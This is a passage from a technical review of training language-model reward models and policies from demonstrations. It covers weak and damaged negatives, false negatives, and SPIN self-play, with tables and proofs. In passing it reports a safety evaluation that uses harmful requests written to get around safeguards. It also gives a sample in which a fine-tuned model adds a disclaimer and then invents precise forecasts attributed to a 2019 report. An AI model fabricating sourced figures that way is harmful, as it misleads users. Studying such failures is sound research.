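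Other results in the same work suggest that demonstrations do much less harm when the pairs train a policy rather than a reward model. On both tasks, DPO on pairs of base outputs and demonstrations scored higher than DPO on the human preference pairs. Self-play fine-tuning, whose first round uses SFT outputs as negatives and demonstrations as positives, scored between 1.75 and 1.77 over three rounds on the harmless task. These scores are slightly below the SFT model's but far above the 1.31 from best-of-50 selection with a reward model trained on the same kind of pairs.

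A policy that learns to write more like GPT-4 picks up GPT-4's habits as well as its merits, and the habits usually do no harm. In best-of-N, the same model writes all the candidates, so a reward model's preference for GPT-4's habits is at best a distraction. The poor results from using demonstrations as positives are therefore much stronger evidence about selection than about policy training.

### Larger models and mixed writers

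Wang and colleagues studied how policy training is affected by which model wrote the answers, using six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained each model by DPO on answer pairs for 10,000 prompts and varied only the source of the pairs. In some runs, the positive came from GPT-4o and the negative from the model itself, as in reward learning from demonstrations. In others, the model wrote several answers, and a separate reward model picked the best and worst as the positive and negative.

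To measure safety, they gave each trained model 100 harmful requests written to get around its safeguards, and counted how often GPT-4o gave the response the worst of five harmfulness ratings. The models trained only on their own answers were the safest in every family. Pairing answers from GPT-4o or another stronger model directly with the model's own gave the worst results.

The training curves are consistent with the model having learned to recognise the writer. The loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps when GPT-4o's answers were the positives, but fell slowly with pairs from a single model. A linear classifier could also separate GPT-4o's answers from the negatives by a wide margin. Across models and data sets, models trained on pairs that were easier to separate tended to be less safe.

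These two kinds of run also differ in how the labels were chosen. In the single-writer pairs, a reward model judged which answer was better, while in the GPT-4o pairs the label depended on who wrote the answer. Another comparison by Wang and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of the writer, because the reward model picked the best and worst answers from a pool written by 11 models. The resulting policies were safer than those trained on direct pairs with GPT-4o but less safe than those trained only on their own answers. Mixing writers therefore seems to do some harm even when the labels reflect quality. However, the best answers in such a pool may mostly come from a few strong models, which would again make the label predictable from the writer.

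On general tasks, the source of the pairs barely changed the average score. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.58 with either GPT-4o's answers or its own as positives. But the average can hide changes that cancel out. Mistral 7B v0.3 scored higher on a test of common falsehoods with GPT-4o's answers as positives than with its own (0.50 against 0.39), and lower on a broad test of knowledge (0.37 against 0.43).

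None of this tests the base-against-SFT reward itself. Wang and colleagues used a reward model to rank answers from the same writer, so both the preferred and rejected answers came from that writer. A developer with only demonstrations cannot do this without a reward model from elsewhere. The results do suggest that the problem of recognising the writer persists in models after GPT-2, and that it can affect policy training as well as selection.

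There is also evidence for keeping the best available positives. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes from theory and experiments on several tasks that the trained policy depends mainly on the quality of the preferred answers and less on that of the rejected ones. It attributes most of the benefit of a larger contrast between the two to better preferred answers. This counts against replacing GPT-4's demonstrations with a small model's imitations of them. The objection is weaker for a separate reward model, which only ranks answers, than for DPO, which trains the policy directly on the positives.

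A developer may be able to keep the demonstrations and still keep the reward model from detecting who wrote each response. One way is to make the negatives by damaging the demonstrations, so that positives and negatives share a style. Wiliński and colleagues instead return to using demonstrations as positives but rely on their eight-feature classifiers, which ignore most signs of authorship but still respond to length.

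## Experiments on how weak or how difficult the negatives should be

A developer can make negatives weaker by sampling them from a weaker model, or keep them close to the demonstrations by deliberately damaging good answers. Either choice affects both the generator's capability, which is the quality of its answers, and its detectability, which is how reliably a reward model can tell those answers from demonstrations. For example, a strong model that puts every answer in a numbered list is capable but easy to detect.

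The table uses the earlier example in which answers vary independently in manner and quality, each with variance 1.

| Source of the negatives | Gap in manner | Gap in quality | Best classifier's accuracy | Reward's correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, demonstrator's style | 0 | 2 | 84% | 1.00 |
| Strong model, odd layout | 2 | 0.2 | 84% | 0.10 |
| Weak model, odd layout | 2 | 2 | 92% | 0.71 |
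| Demonstrations with small errors added | 0 | 0.5 | 60% | 1.00 |

The classifier is equally accurate in the first two rows, but in the second it has learned almost nothing about quality. A developer therefore can't judge whether a generator is suitable from the classifier's accuracy alone.

### Answers from weaker models

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, trained a reward model without expert demonstrations and used it to train a language model called ALMoST. They assumed that larger language models give better answers, and that more and better example conversations in the prompt also improve the answers. They used these assumptions to rank five set-ups of LLaMA, Meta's family of models trained only to predict text. The 30-billion-parameter model with three conversations written by Kim and colleagues ranked first, followed by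 the 30-billion model with five conversations from an existing set, the 13-billion model with three, and the 7-billion model with three and then with one. The five answers to each request formed up to ten pairs, and the 13-billion model's answer was the negative in two pairs and the positive in two others.

To check the ranking, they had GPT-4 compare answers from several set-ups with those of Alpaca, another 7-billion-parameter model, on 80 questions, showing each pair of answers in both orders. The 7-billion model won 12 of the 160 comparisons with one of the existing conversations in its prompt, and the 30-billion model won 39 with five. But the 7-billion model won 52 with the three new conversations. Prompting mattered more than a fourfold increase in size, so size alone is a poor measure of how weak a generator is. The new conversations also encouraged longer answers, which may have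 made the top set-up easier to detect.

Kim and colleagues filtered a possible 100,000 pairs down to about 13,000. They discarded answers with phrases such as "I don't know" and pairs whose supposedly better answer was suspiciously short. They also required agreement from a second reward model, trained on 20,000 answer pairs from the question-and-answer site StackExchange.

The resulting reward model agreed with human preferences on the helpful part of HH-RLHF 65.2% of the time, compared with 59.4% for always choosing the longer answer and 71.8% for a reward model trained on the human preferences. Without the filter for phrases and length, agreement fell to 55.5%. So the difference in capability provided a usable signal only after Kim and colleagues removed many pairs in which the stronger set-up had probably failed.

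Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested whether the gap between two weak models is enough to improve a stronger one. They used preference training with DPO, without demonstrations or a separate reward model. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, to prefer one small model's answers over those of a smaller model from the same family. They averaged the scores over 11 standard tests.

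| Training pairs | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 |

The original pairs came largely from much stronger models, and GPT-4o had graded the answers. But positives from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, which itself scored 57.5, were equally useful when paired with negatives from a smaller Qwen model.

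A simpler experiment shows how this is possible. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. After fine-tuning on answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO training to prefer three headings over two, it wrote 81.1, making nearly every word a heading. When the pairs were reversed, it wrote 1.1. The model learned the direction of the difference and went far beyond either answer, so any irrelevant difference between positives and negatives could be exaggerated in the same way.

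Geng and colleagues also tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o grade the answers from 1 to 5. The trained policy improved as the average gap in grades widened to about 0.55, but larger gaps brought no further gain. Two pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the policy worse. During this training, the policy became less likely to produce either the preferred or the rejected answers. Because both were much better than its own answers, Geng and colleagues suspect the policy was unlearning good behaviour. That problem is specific to DPO, and a separate reward model could still learn something useful from the same pairs.

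Labelling the larger model's answer as better is sometimes wrong. The rule matched GPT-4o's judgment on 80.5% of the pairs that ranked a 3B model's answer above a 1.5B model's. Relabelling the pairs with GPT-4o's judgments gave an average score of 62.9, no better than the 63.4 from the simple rule. A sizeable minority of wrong labels apparently does little harm if the errors aren't all biased in the same direction.

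Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression. If the preferred labels come from a teacher with parameters $\theta_c$ and the rejected labels from a teacher with parameters $\theta_r$, the average update points along

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}.$$

When both teachers make the same error, it cancels out. The remaining errors do little harm unless they align with the student's errors, which is unlikely for randomly chosen teachers with many parameters. For instance, with more than 2,000 parameters, at least 90% of pairs with one teacher that is 70% accurate and another that is 60% accurate can improve a student that is 80% accurate.

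Two language models from one family aren't random draws, but they probably share many habits, and these would cancel too. When an expert's demonstration is paired with a very weak model's answer, the gap in quality is large but the writers' habits don't cancel, so the reward model may learn to recognise the writer. The delta learning results therefore support weak negatives mainly when the positives are written in the same style as the negatives.

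### Damaging good behaviour on purpose

Producing both sides of each pair from the same source is one way to keep the style constant. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) did this for video games and simulated robots with D-REX, the method in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*. They trained a policy to copy the demonstrations, much as SFT does, and then made it worse by replacing some of its actions with random ones. For the games, they recorded 20 games at each of five noise levels, with random actions 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the time. They used the Bradley–Terry loss to train the reward model to score less noisy play above noisier play. None of the pairs included the original demonstrations.

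Adding more noise gives progressively worse negatives, from nearly perfect copies of the demonstrations to random play. It also helps the reward model ignore irrelevant features, because a feature that is equally common at every noise level is no use for ranking the recordings. If the features that noise removes are the ones that matter, the reward model can then score better behaviour above the demonstrations.

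Brown and colleagues used demonstrations from partly trained agents, which left room for improvement. Policies trained on the learned reward beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. In the game Breakout, D-REX scored 94.7, compared with 59.0 for the best demonstration and 0.3 for generative adversarial imitation learning. The exception was Pong, where D-REX scored −9.5 and the demonstrations averaged 3.7. These results are from the best of three training runs, so a typical run may do worse.

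D-REX depends on the assumption that more noise makes behaviour steadily worse. Brown and colleagues found that this nearly held on their tasks, but *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) warns that it may fail in more complex domains. In text, even replacing 2% of tokens at random would leave only 0.2% of 300-token answers intact, and most of the rest would contain several nonsensical words. A reward model trained on such negatives might learn to reward little beyond fluency.

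*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents R-AIRL, which trains a reward model on worked solutions to problems and uses solutions with targeted errors as negative samples. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the researchers damaged solutions by flipping the signs of arithmetic operations, changing numbers by small random amounts, and swapping the final answer with an earlier number in the solution. For multiple-choice questions in medicine and general science, they gave ChatGPT-5.2 the correct solution and asked it to write plausible reasoning towards each wrong option in the same format.

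R-AIRL also labels the policy's own solutions by whether their final answer matches the demonstration's. Matching solutions join the demonstrations as positives, and the others join the damaged solutions as negatives. The policy's style and the demonstrator's style therefore each appear among both the positives and the negatives. The researchers tested each addition with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K. The table's third column gives the gain in percentage points from letting the reward model choose among the trained policy's solutions, and the last column gives the chance that a correct solution outscores a wrong one.

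| Reward model's training pairs | Policy's accuracy | Gain from selection | Correct outscores wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching of final answers | 31% | +4 | 62% |
| Matching of final answers | 56% | +8 | 77% |
| With changed numbers | 58% | +10 | 78% |
| With swapped numbers | 56% | +15 | 84% |
| With flipped signs | 56% | +18 | 85% |

Matching the final answers produced nearly all of the improvement in the policy. Adding the damaged solutions hardly changed the policy's accuracy but more than doubled the gain from selection. The reward's correlation with correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47 with matching and to 0.54 with all the damage added, while its correlation with formatting ended at 0.11. This suggests that damaged demonstrations reduce the reward model's reliance on style, at least on this task, but the comparison used only one small model and one data set.

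Artificial errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. A changed number often contradicts the next line of the solution, whereas a policy that makes a mistake usually continues consistently from it. The researchers tested whether the reward drops where a solution first goes wrong. The best model located the error within seven tokens 86.1% of the time, compared with 56% by chance. But they made the test errors the same way as the training negatives, by changing numbers and operations, so the result is weaker evidence that the reward model can locate a policy's own mistakes.

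Other domains need different kinds of damage. *ECPO* (2026), which ranks candidate chains of events, creates negatives by inserting, deleting or replacing events, shifting their times, or swapping the roles of the people and things involved. It excludes these artificial chains from its test sets, so a reward model can't raise its test score merely by recognising the damage.

### Easy or hard negatives

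Easy negatives are usually labelled correctly. If the quality of demonstrations and negatives is normally distributed with variance 1, and the means are two units apart, a random negative is better than its demonstration 8% of the time. This rises to 24% when the means are one unit apart and 36% when they are half a unit apart. Easy negatives also give a clear signal early in training, but the reward model learns little more from them once it can reject them confidently.

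Hard negatives are useful because an improving policy makes fewer obvious mistakes. *PAKT* (2026) describes a robot that learns tasks such as inserting a memory module into a computer. Its reward comes from a classifier that judges success from images. The researchers included failures that looked almost like success among the negatives, such as a module only partly inserted or in the wrong slot, so that the classifier would learn not to reward them. If all the negatives had shown the robot far from the slot, the classifier could have learned to reward the robot just for being near it.

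These hard negatives have reliable labels because a person marked the successful frames. Damaged demonstrations also have fairly reliable labels, because whoever damages them knows where the error is. A strong generator also provides hard negatives, but some of them are good answers mislabeled as negatives.

*Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) directly compares negatives of different quality, though it trains a policy using a verifier, a program that checks answers, and learns no reward model. The researchers kept two correct solutions per prompt fixed and added one wrong solution. Adding a wrong solution that the verifier had scored 0.1 raised the policy's average accuracy by 1.64 points compared with using no negatives, while adding one scored 0 raised it by 0.03 points. This favours better negatives, but each condition was trained only once. In a related test, one negative per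 prompt raised accuracy by 1.40 points and a second lowered it by 0.45.

### False negatives

A false negative is a model output that the reward model learns to score below the demonstration even though it is just as good. False negatives become more common as the policy improves. Suppose demonstrations are correct 95% of the time and the reward model can tell answers apart only by whether they are correct. The ideal reward then gives a correct answer the following advantage over a wrong one.

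| Policy's accuracy | Pairs in which both answers are correct | Advantage of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5.9 |
| 50% | 48% | 2.9 |
| 90% | 86% | 0.7 |
| 95% | 90% | 0.0 |

False negatives weaken the signal, but even with many of them, the ideal reward ranks correct answers above wrong ones until the policy is as accurate as the demonstrator. The greater danger is that a real reward model can detect other differences between demonstrations and policy outputs. When the policy is 90% accurate, correctness can't explain the label in 86% of pairs, but a favourite phrase or a typing error might.

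*Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) describes this process for simulated agents. Early in training, only the expert succeeds, so the classifier can use success to identify the expert. Once the agent succeeds too, the classifier has to rely on quirks of the demonstrations that may be unrelated to the task. It can eventually give the agent's successes as little reward as its failures.

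One possible remedy is to treat model outputs as unlabelled instead of bad. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (2019) applies a method that assumes a share $\eta$ of the outputs is as good as the demonstrations. In the notation for the classification loss, with $y$ now an unlabelled output, a common form is

$$L = -\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log D(x,y^+)\big] + \max\Big(0,\; -\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1-D(x,y))\big] + \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1-D(x,y^+))\big]\Big).$$

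The second part estimates the loss on the bad outputs alone by taking the loss on all outputs and subtracting the part expected from the good ones. The maximum keeps this estimate from becoming negative, which would encourage overfitting.

With this method, the reward still depends on style. Where the assumption about $\eta$ holds, the best $D$ is $\eta\,p(y|x)/q(y|x)$, which ranks answers by the same density ratio as the ordinary loss. The method can make training with limited data more stable, but it assumes that good outputs are distributed like the demonstrations. A good answer that looks nothing like the expert's would still get a low score. The developer also has to estimate $\eta$ and raise it as the policy improves.

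*Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) applies the same idea to the demonstrations, treating them as a mixture of good and bad behaviour. This may suit a developer who doubts the demonstrations more than the policy.

### What checking answers costs

R-AIRL deals with false negatives more directly by comparing final answers. Moving a correct model output to the positives is probably better than discarding it. If a developer discarded all correct outputs, every remaining text in the policy's style would be a negative, and the reward model could learn to penalise that style.

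However, if a demonstration ends with the correct answer, checking whether another solution ends the same way is what a verifier does. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls its method verifier-free because it uses only the demonstrations. A developer who can make this check can also reward the policy directly for correct answers. The researchers tried this with three models on three data sets, and the direct reward gave higher accuracy than the best version of R-AIRL in all nine cases, by 1.2 to 5.2 points. A learned reward is still useful for choosing among solutions to new problems, where no reference answer exists.

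Matching final answers also introduces labelling errors. On questions with ten options, a policy that guesses will match the demonstration about one time in ten, and R-AIRL then treats its reasoning as good. If a solution goes wrong only in the last line, all of it counts as a negative. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes a similar problem in reward models that score individual steps, where later mistakes lower the scores of correct steps and later corrections raise the scores of wrong ones.

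Many tasks have no final answer to compare. Two good letters of advice may have almost no sentences in common, so a developer who wanted to remove the false negatives would need a person or another model to judge which letters are good. That would bring back much of the labelling work that training on demonstrations avoids.

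## Self-play experiments: negatives from the previous version of the model

Checking or damaging answers isn't possible for every task, but a developer can always sample negatives from the model they are about to train, and sample new ones after each stretch of training. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, turned this into a method called SPIN. It starts from an SFT model and repeats the same round several times:

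1. The current model, $\pi_t$, writes one answer to each prompt in the demonstration data.
2. The developer pairs each of these answers, as the negative, with the demonstration for the same prompt.
3. A copy of the model, $\pi$, trains on the pairs and becomes $\pi_{t+1}$.
4. The new model writes the negatives for the next round.

SPIN has no reward network. It puts the implicit reward, measured relative to the old model, into the Bradley–Terry loss:

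$$L_{\text{SPIN}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_t(y^+|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_t(y^-|x)}\right)\right], \qquad y^- \sim \pi_t.$$

This is the DPO loss with the previous model as the reference and authorship in place of preference labels.

### Deriving the loss from a game

Chen and colleagues derive the loss from a two-player game. One player scores answers with a function $f$ and tries to maximise the average gap between demonstrations and the old model's answers, $\mathbb{E}[f(x,y^+) - f(x,y^-)]$. This objective has no maximum, because multiplying $f$ by ten also multiplies the gap by ten. They therefore apply the logistic loss, so that widening the gap brings less and less benefit.

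The other player generates answers to maximise its average score under $f$, with a KL penalty for moving away from $\pi_t$. Its best policy therefore has the usual closed form, $\hat\pi \propto \pi_t\exp(f/\beta)$.

For an arbitrary $f$, there may be no language model that matches $\hat\pi$. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing only functions of the form $f = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_t)$, where $\pi$ is itself a language model. Substituting this into the closed form cancels $\pi_t$ and leaves $\hat\pi = \pi$. The model whose $f$ best separates demonstrations from old answers is therefore also the best reply to that $f$, so one training run updates both players.

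### One pair worked out

Suppose the old model assigns a log-probability of −120 to a demonstration and −90 to its own answer. The table shows two possible new models, with $\beta = 0.1$.

| | Old model | New model A | New model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the demonstration | −120 | −118 | −123 |
| Log-probability of the negative | −90 | −95 | −100 |
| Implicit reward of the demonstration | 0 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
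| Implicit reward of the negative | 0 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Gap | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Loss | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

For model A, the demonstration's reward is $0.1 \times (-118 + 120) = 0.2$ and the negative's is $0.1 \times (-95 + 90) = -0.5$. The gap is 0.7, and the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-0.7}) = 0.40$. Model A still gives the negative a far higher probability than the demonstration, but this doesn't affect the loss, which depends only on how the two probabilities have changed.

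Model B has the same loss, although it is only 5% as likely as the old model to produce the demonstration, because it lowered the negative's probability even more. Demonstrations can also become less likely in real training. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs*, found that the demonstrations' implicit reward kept falling and stayed below zero unless they changed the loss. They multiply a demonstration's implicit reward by six whenever it is zero or negative, so that the loss penalises such a fall more heavily.

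### When training stops changing the model

Chen and colleagues prove that a round of training leaves the model unchanged only when the model already matches the demonstrations. They assume that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the demonstrator's distribution $p$ exactly, and that the loss is a convex, decreasing function of the gap with a negative slope at zero, such as the logistic loss. The theorem applies when training reaches the lowest possible loss on unlimited data.

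If $\pi_t = p$, the positives and negatives come from the same distribution, so each pair is equally likely to occur in either order. Because the loss is convex, any change to the model that lowers the loss on a pair raises it by at least as much on the reversed pair. Staying at $\pi_t$ is therefore optimal for any $\beta$.

If $\pi_t \neq p$, there is some $\beta$ for which keeping $\pi_t$ isn't optimal. At $\beta = 0$, the demonstrator's distribution $p$ has the same loss as the current model $\pi_t$. As $\beta$ rises from zero, the loss at $p$ initially falls at a rate proportional to the sum of the two KL divergences between $p$ and $\pi_t$. For a small enough positive $\beta$, $p$ therefore has a lower loss than $\pi_t$.

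This shows where training can stop, but doesn't guarantee that it will get there. A second theorem is that, with the logistic loss, a fully optimised round gives $\pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_t\,(p/\pi_t)^{1/\beta}$. This is the earlier formula for policy training on the log-density ratio, with $\pi_t$ as both generator and reference model.

Chen and colleagues read this formula as further evidence that the process converges to the demonstrator, but it implies convergence only if $\beta$ is above 0.5. Each round multiplies the model's error in the log-odds between any two answers by $1 - 1/\beta$. With $\beta = 5$, each round removes a fifth of the error. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value used for most of the experiment, each round would reverse the error's sign and make it nine times as large.

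In the example of good, flat and broken answers, one exact round at $\beta = 0.1$ would raise the SFT model's share of good answers from 50% to more than 99.9%. The next round would make nearly every answer broken, because broken answers would by then be far rarer in the model's outputs than in the demonstrations. Real training avoids these swings mainly because it stops long before the minimum. SPIN's stability at this setting therefore depends on small learning rates and short rounds, which the theorems don't cover.

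### Four rounds on a 7-billion-parameter model

Chen and colleagues started from Zephyr-7B-SFT, a version of Mistral 7B that Hugging Face had fine-tuned on UltraChat200k, a set of 200,000 conversations. They drew 50,000 prompts from the same set and used only the first exchange of each conversation. OpenAI's models produced the UltraChat conversations, so the demonstrations came from a stronger language model, although the paper describes them as human-written.

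The first round used 50,000 pairs, and each later round used 50,000 new pairs plus the 50,000 generated for the round before. Training made two passes over the pairs in each round. On eight A100 processors, generating a round's negatives took about an hour and a half, and training took 4.3 hours in the first round and 8.6 hours in later ones.

The table shows the average score on the six tests of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard and the individual scores on three of them: school mathematics (GSM8K), resistance to common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) and broad knowledge (MMLU).

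| Model | Average | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 59.93 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 |
| One more pass of SFT | 57.23 | 25.85 | 44.39 | 57.89 |
| DPO on preference data | 61.31 | 33.43 | 55.19 | 58.52 |
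| SPIN, round 4, then DPO | 64.05 | 37.98 | 60.07 | 59.68 |

GSM8K and TruthfulQA account for more than three quarters of the total gain, while the knowledge score fell slightly. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades open-ended answers out of ten, the score rose from 5.94 to 6.78 over three rounds.

The sample answers show both real improvement and imitation of style. One prompt gave two addresses in Bonn and asked whether they were the same place. The SFT model and the round-1 model wrongly answered yes, and the models from rounds 2 and 3 correctly answered no. On another prompt, the model learned the demonstrator's opening better than the reason for it. The prompt asked how the economy of Horsham, an English town, compared with its neighbours, and the demonstrator disclaimed access to the latest data and suggested official statistics. After round 1, the model opened with a similar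 disclaimer but then described the local economy anyway. By round 3, it followed the disclaimer with precise growth forecasts, which it attributed to a 2019 report.

### Comparisons with other training

Another pass of supervised fine-tuning lowered the average by 0.91 points, so the SPIN gain didn't come simply from seeing the demonstrations again. In a separate comparison, second and third passes of fine-tuning improved the average by less than a point. Results from one pass of SPIN kept improving as the data grew from 14,000 to 26,000 to 50,000 pairs.

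The DPO model was trained on about 62,000 preference pairs with GPT-4 ratings. SPIN, which used no preference labels, scored half a point lower after one round and higher from the second round on. But the DPO pairs also had different prompts and different positives, so this comparison is better evidence about the two data sets than about the choice of negatives. Running DPO after SPIN added 0.89 points, so the preference data contained something the model had not learned from self-play.

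Chen and colleagues also trained for longer on the fixed negatives from round 1. Most of the improvement came in the first two passes, and further training never reached the score of round 2. This favours new negatives over longer training on old ones. However, round 2 used twice as many pairs, half of them from round 1, so the greater variety of negatives may explain some of its advantage.

Keeping the old pairs also changes what the theorem implies. Suppose the current model already matches the demonstrator, but half the negatives come from its less accurate predecessor. The reward then still measures a difference from that predecessor, so training moves the model past the demonstrator. If the predecessor is the SFT model from the three-answer example, an exact round at $\beta = 1$ raises the current model's share of good answers from the demonstrator's 70% to 78%.

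### Where the gains level off

The average rose by 2.66 points in the first round, then by 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model had reached a limit, which fits the theorem, since the demonstrations are a fixed target. But they also cut the learning rate to a fifth of its earlier value in rounds 3 and 4, and raised $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 in round 4. At $\beta = 5$, the 0.7 gap in the worked pair requires a relative change in log-probability of 0.14 instead of 7, so the last round would probably have changed the model very little even if it had much left to learn.

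Reruns of SPIN on newer models also show small gains after the first round. Li, Zhou and colleagues ran four rounds on two models they had fine-tuned on UltraChat200k. Llama 3.1 8B's average on the same six tests rose from 63.93 to 64.82 in the first round and was 64.88 after the fourth. Qwen 2.5 1.5B improved more gradually, from 56.28 to 57.13 and eventually 57.61. On a harder set of tests, it peaked in the third round. One or two rounds therefore seem to bring most of the benefit, and later rounds can be unstable when the negatives start to resemble the demonstrations.

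### The same loss from inverse reinforcement learning

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, arrived at nearly the same algorithm without a game. They use maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning, the approach that Cai and colleagues later applied to reasoning:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y^+|x)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

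As before, the $\log Z(x)$ term brings in the policy's own answers as negatives. The exact gradient is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y^+) - \nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y^-)\big], \qquad y^- \sim \pi_\theta.$$

Li and colleagues derive two algorithms from this gradient. The explicit version, RFT, trains a separate reward network and then trains the policy on its scores by reinforcement learning. The implicit version, IRFT, replaces the reward with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so it needs only one model. In both, the developer chooses how many training steps to take before sampling new negatives. SPIN is the special case of IRFT that samples new negatives only once per round of two full passes through the data.

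The average of $\nabla\log\pi(y^-|x)$ over a model's own answers is zero, because its probabilities always sum to one. If the negatives come from exactly the current model, they add noise to the implicit gradient above but don't change its average, so on average only the SFT gradient remains. Li and colleagues note that writing the policy directly as a language model makes this a supervised problem. The first step of each SPIN round also follows the SFT gradient on average, scaled down, because the new model is still identical to the generator.

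Any systematic difference from SFT must therefore come from the logistic loss and from the negatives becoming outdated between refreshes. Once the model has moved away from the generator, lowering the probability of the generator's answers does affect the average update. A developer who refreshed both the negatives and the reference model at every step would be doing a noisy form of SFT. The usual argument for using fresh negatives to train a separate reward model doesn't apply directly to this loss.

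### Refreshing more or less often

Li and colleagues tested the implicit version on Zephyr-7B-SFT and Pythia 1.4B, using 50,000 UltraChat demonstrations. The table gives the average leaderboard score for each refresh interval, measured in passes over the data.

| New negatives after | Pythia, 2 passes | Pythia, 4 passes | Zephyr, 2 passes | Zephyr, 4 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 passes (SPIN) | 37.35 | 37.18 | 60.32 | 61.02 |
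| 0.4 of a pass | 37.36 | 37.69 | 60.71 | 61.03 |
| 0.25 of a pass | 37.43 | 37.57 | 59.85 | 60.25 |

The starting scores were 37.27 for Pythia and 59.48 for Zephyr. Li and colleagues recommend refreshing the negatives five times in two passes, and suggest that more frequent refreshing adds variance. The evidence for this is weak. After four passes, Zephyr scored the same with two refreshes as with ten, and lower with sixteen. Pythia's scores all lie within about half a point of each other, and it did little better than guessing on MMLU and solved at most 2.4% of the GSM8K problems. Differences this small could easily be chance, since each setting has only one score and no measure of variation.

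The experiment is also a partial replication of SPIN. Two rounds improved Zephyr by 1.5 points, compared with 4.0 in the original paper, although the two groups scored some of the tests differently.

Li and colleagues prove that both algorithms approach a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. With $T$ refreshes and $K$ steps between them, their bound on the squared gradient shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{TK} + 1/T$. The second term depends only on the number of refreshes, so the bound does not guarantee convergence for a long run on frozen negatives. The proof assumes that the policy's probabilities stay away from zero. The authors say it is unclear which policy the algorithms reach.

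They tested the explicit version on Pythia, using 10,000 preferred answers from HH-RLHF as demonstrations. To save computation, they trained the reward model once and then the policy, so the negatives were never updated. A published reward model scored the resulting policy higher than one fine-tuned on the same answers. They had also used that reward model to choose the 10,000 demonstrations, so the comparison may have favoured the policy that fit its scoring most closely.

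### What later work keeps

By 2026, SPIN had become a standard reference point. The tutorial by Zeng and colleagues presents it as one of the basic ways to learn from demonstrations, alongside supervised fine-tuning and generative adversarial imitation learning. Most of its successors still train in rounds and use the model's own outputs as negatives, but change the loss. *SPACE* (2025) replaces the gap between the real and generated answers with separate terms for each. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) keeps the rounds but aims to fix unstable optimisation and a mismatch between the training objective and how the model generates answers. Li, Zhou and colleagues draw negatives from the three latest versions of the model.

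Other researchers keep the contest between policy and scorer but make the scorer a separate role again. Cai and colleagues, for example, use a critic that, like the policy, learns to reason before it responds. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) instead learns the reward without negatives. It shows that, under standard assumptions, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on tokens is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning, so an SFT model already contains an implicit reward for every token. It then uses this reward to train the SFT model further with reinforcement learning.

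### Why better scores do not prove a better reward

SPIN's implicit reward compares two versions of the policy, but Chen and colleagues evaluated only the policy. Higher leaderboard scores show that the updates helped the model answer test questions, but not that the reward would rank two new answers correctly or be useful for training another model. The gain in mathematics, for example, could come from a habit of writing out the steps, even if the reward didn't distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones laid out in the same way.

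The implicit reward vanishes at convergence, like the reward from a classifier trained on refreshed negatives. A developer who wanted a usable reward could instead take the log-ratio between the final model and the original SFT model, which is the sum of the log-ratios from successive rounds. Using this reward for best-of-N selection among another model's answers would then test it separately from the policy that produced it.

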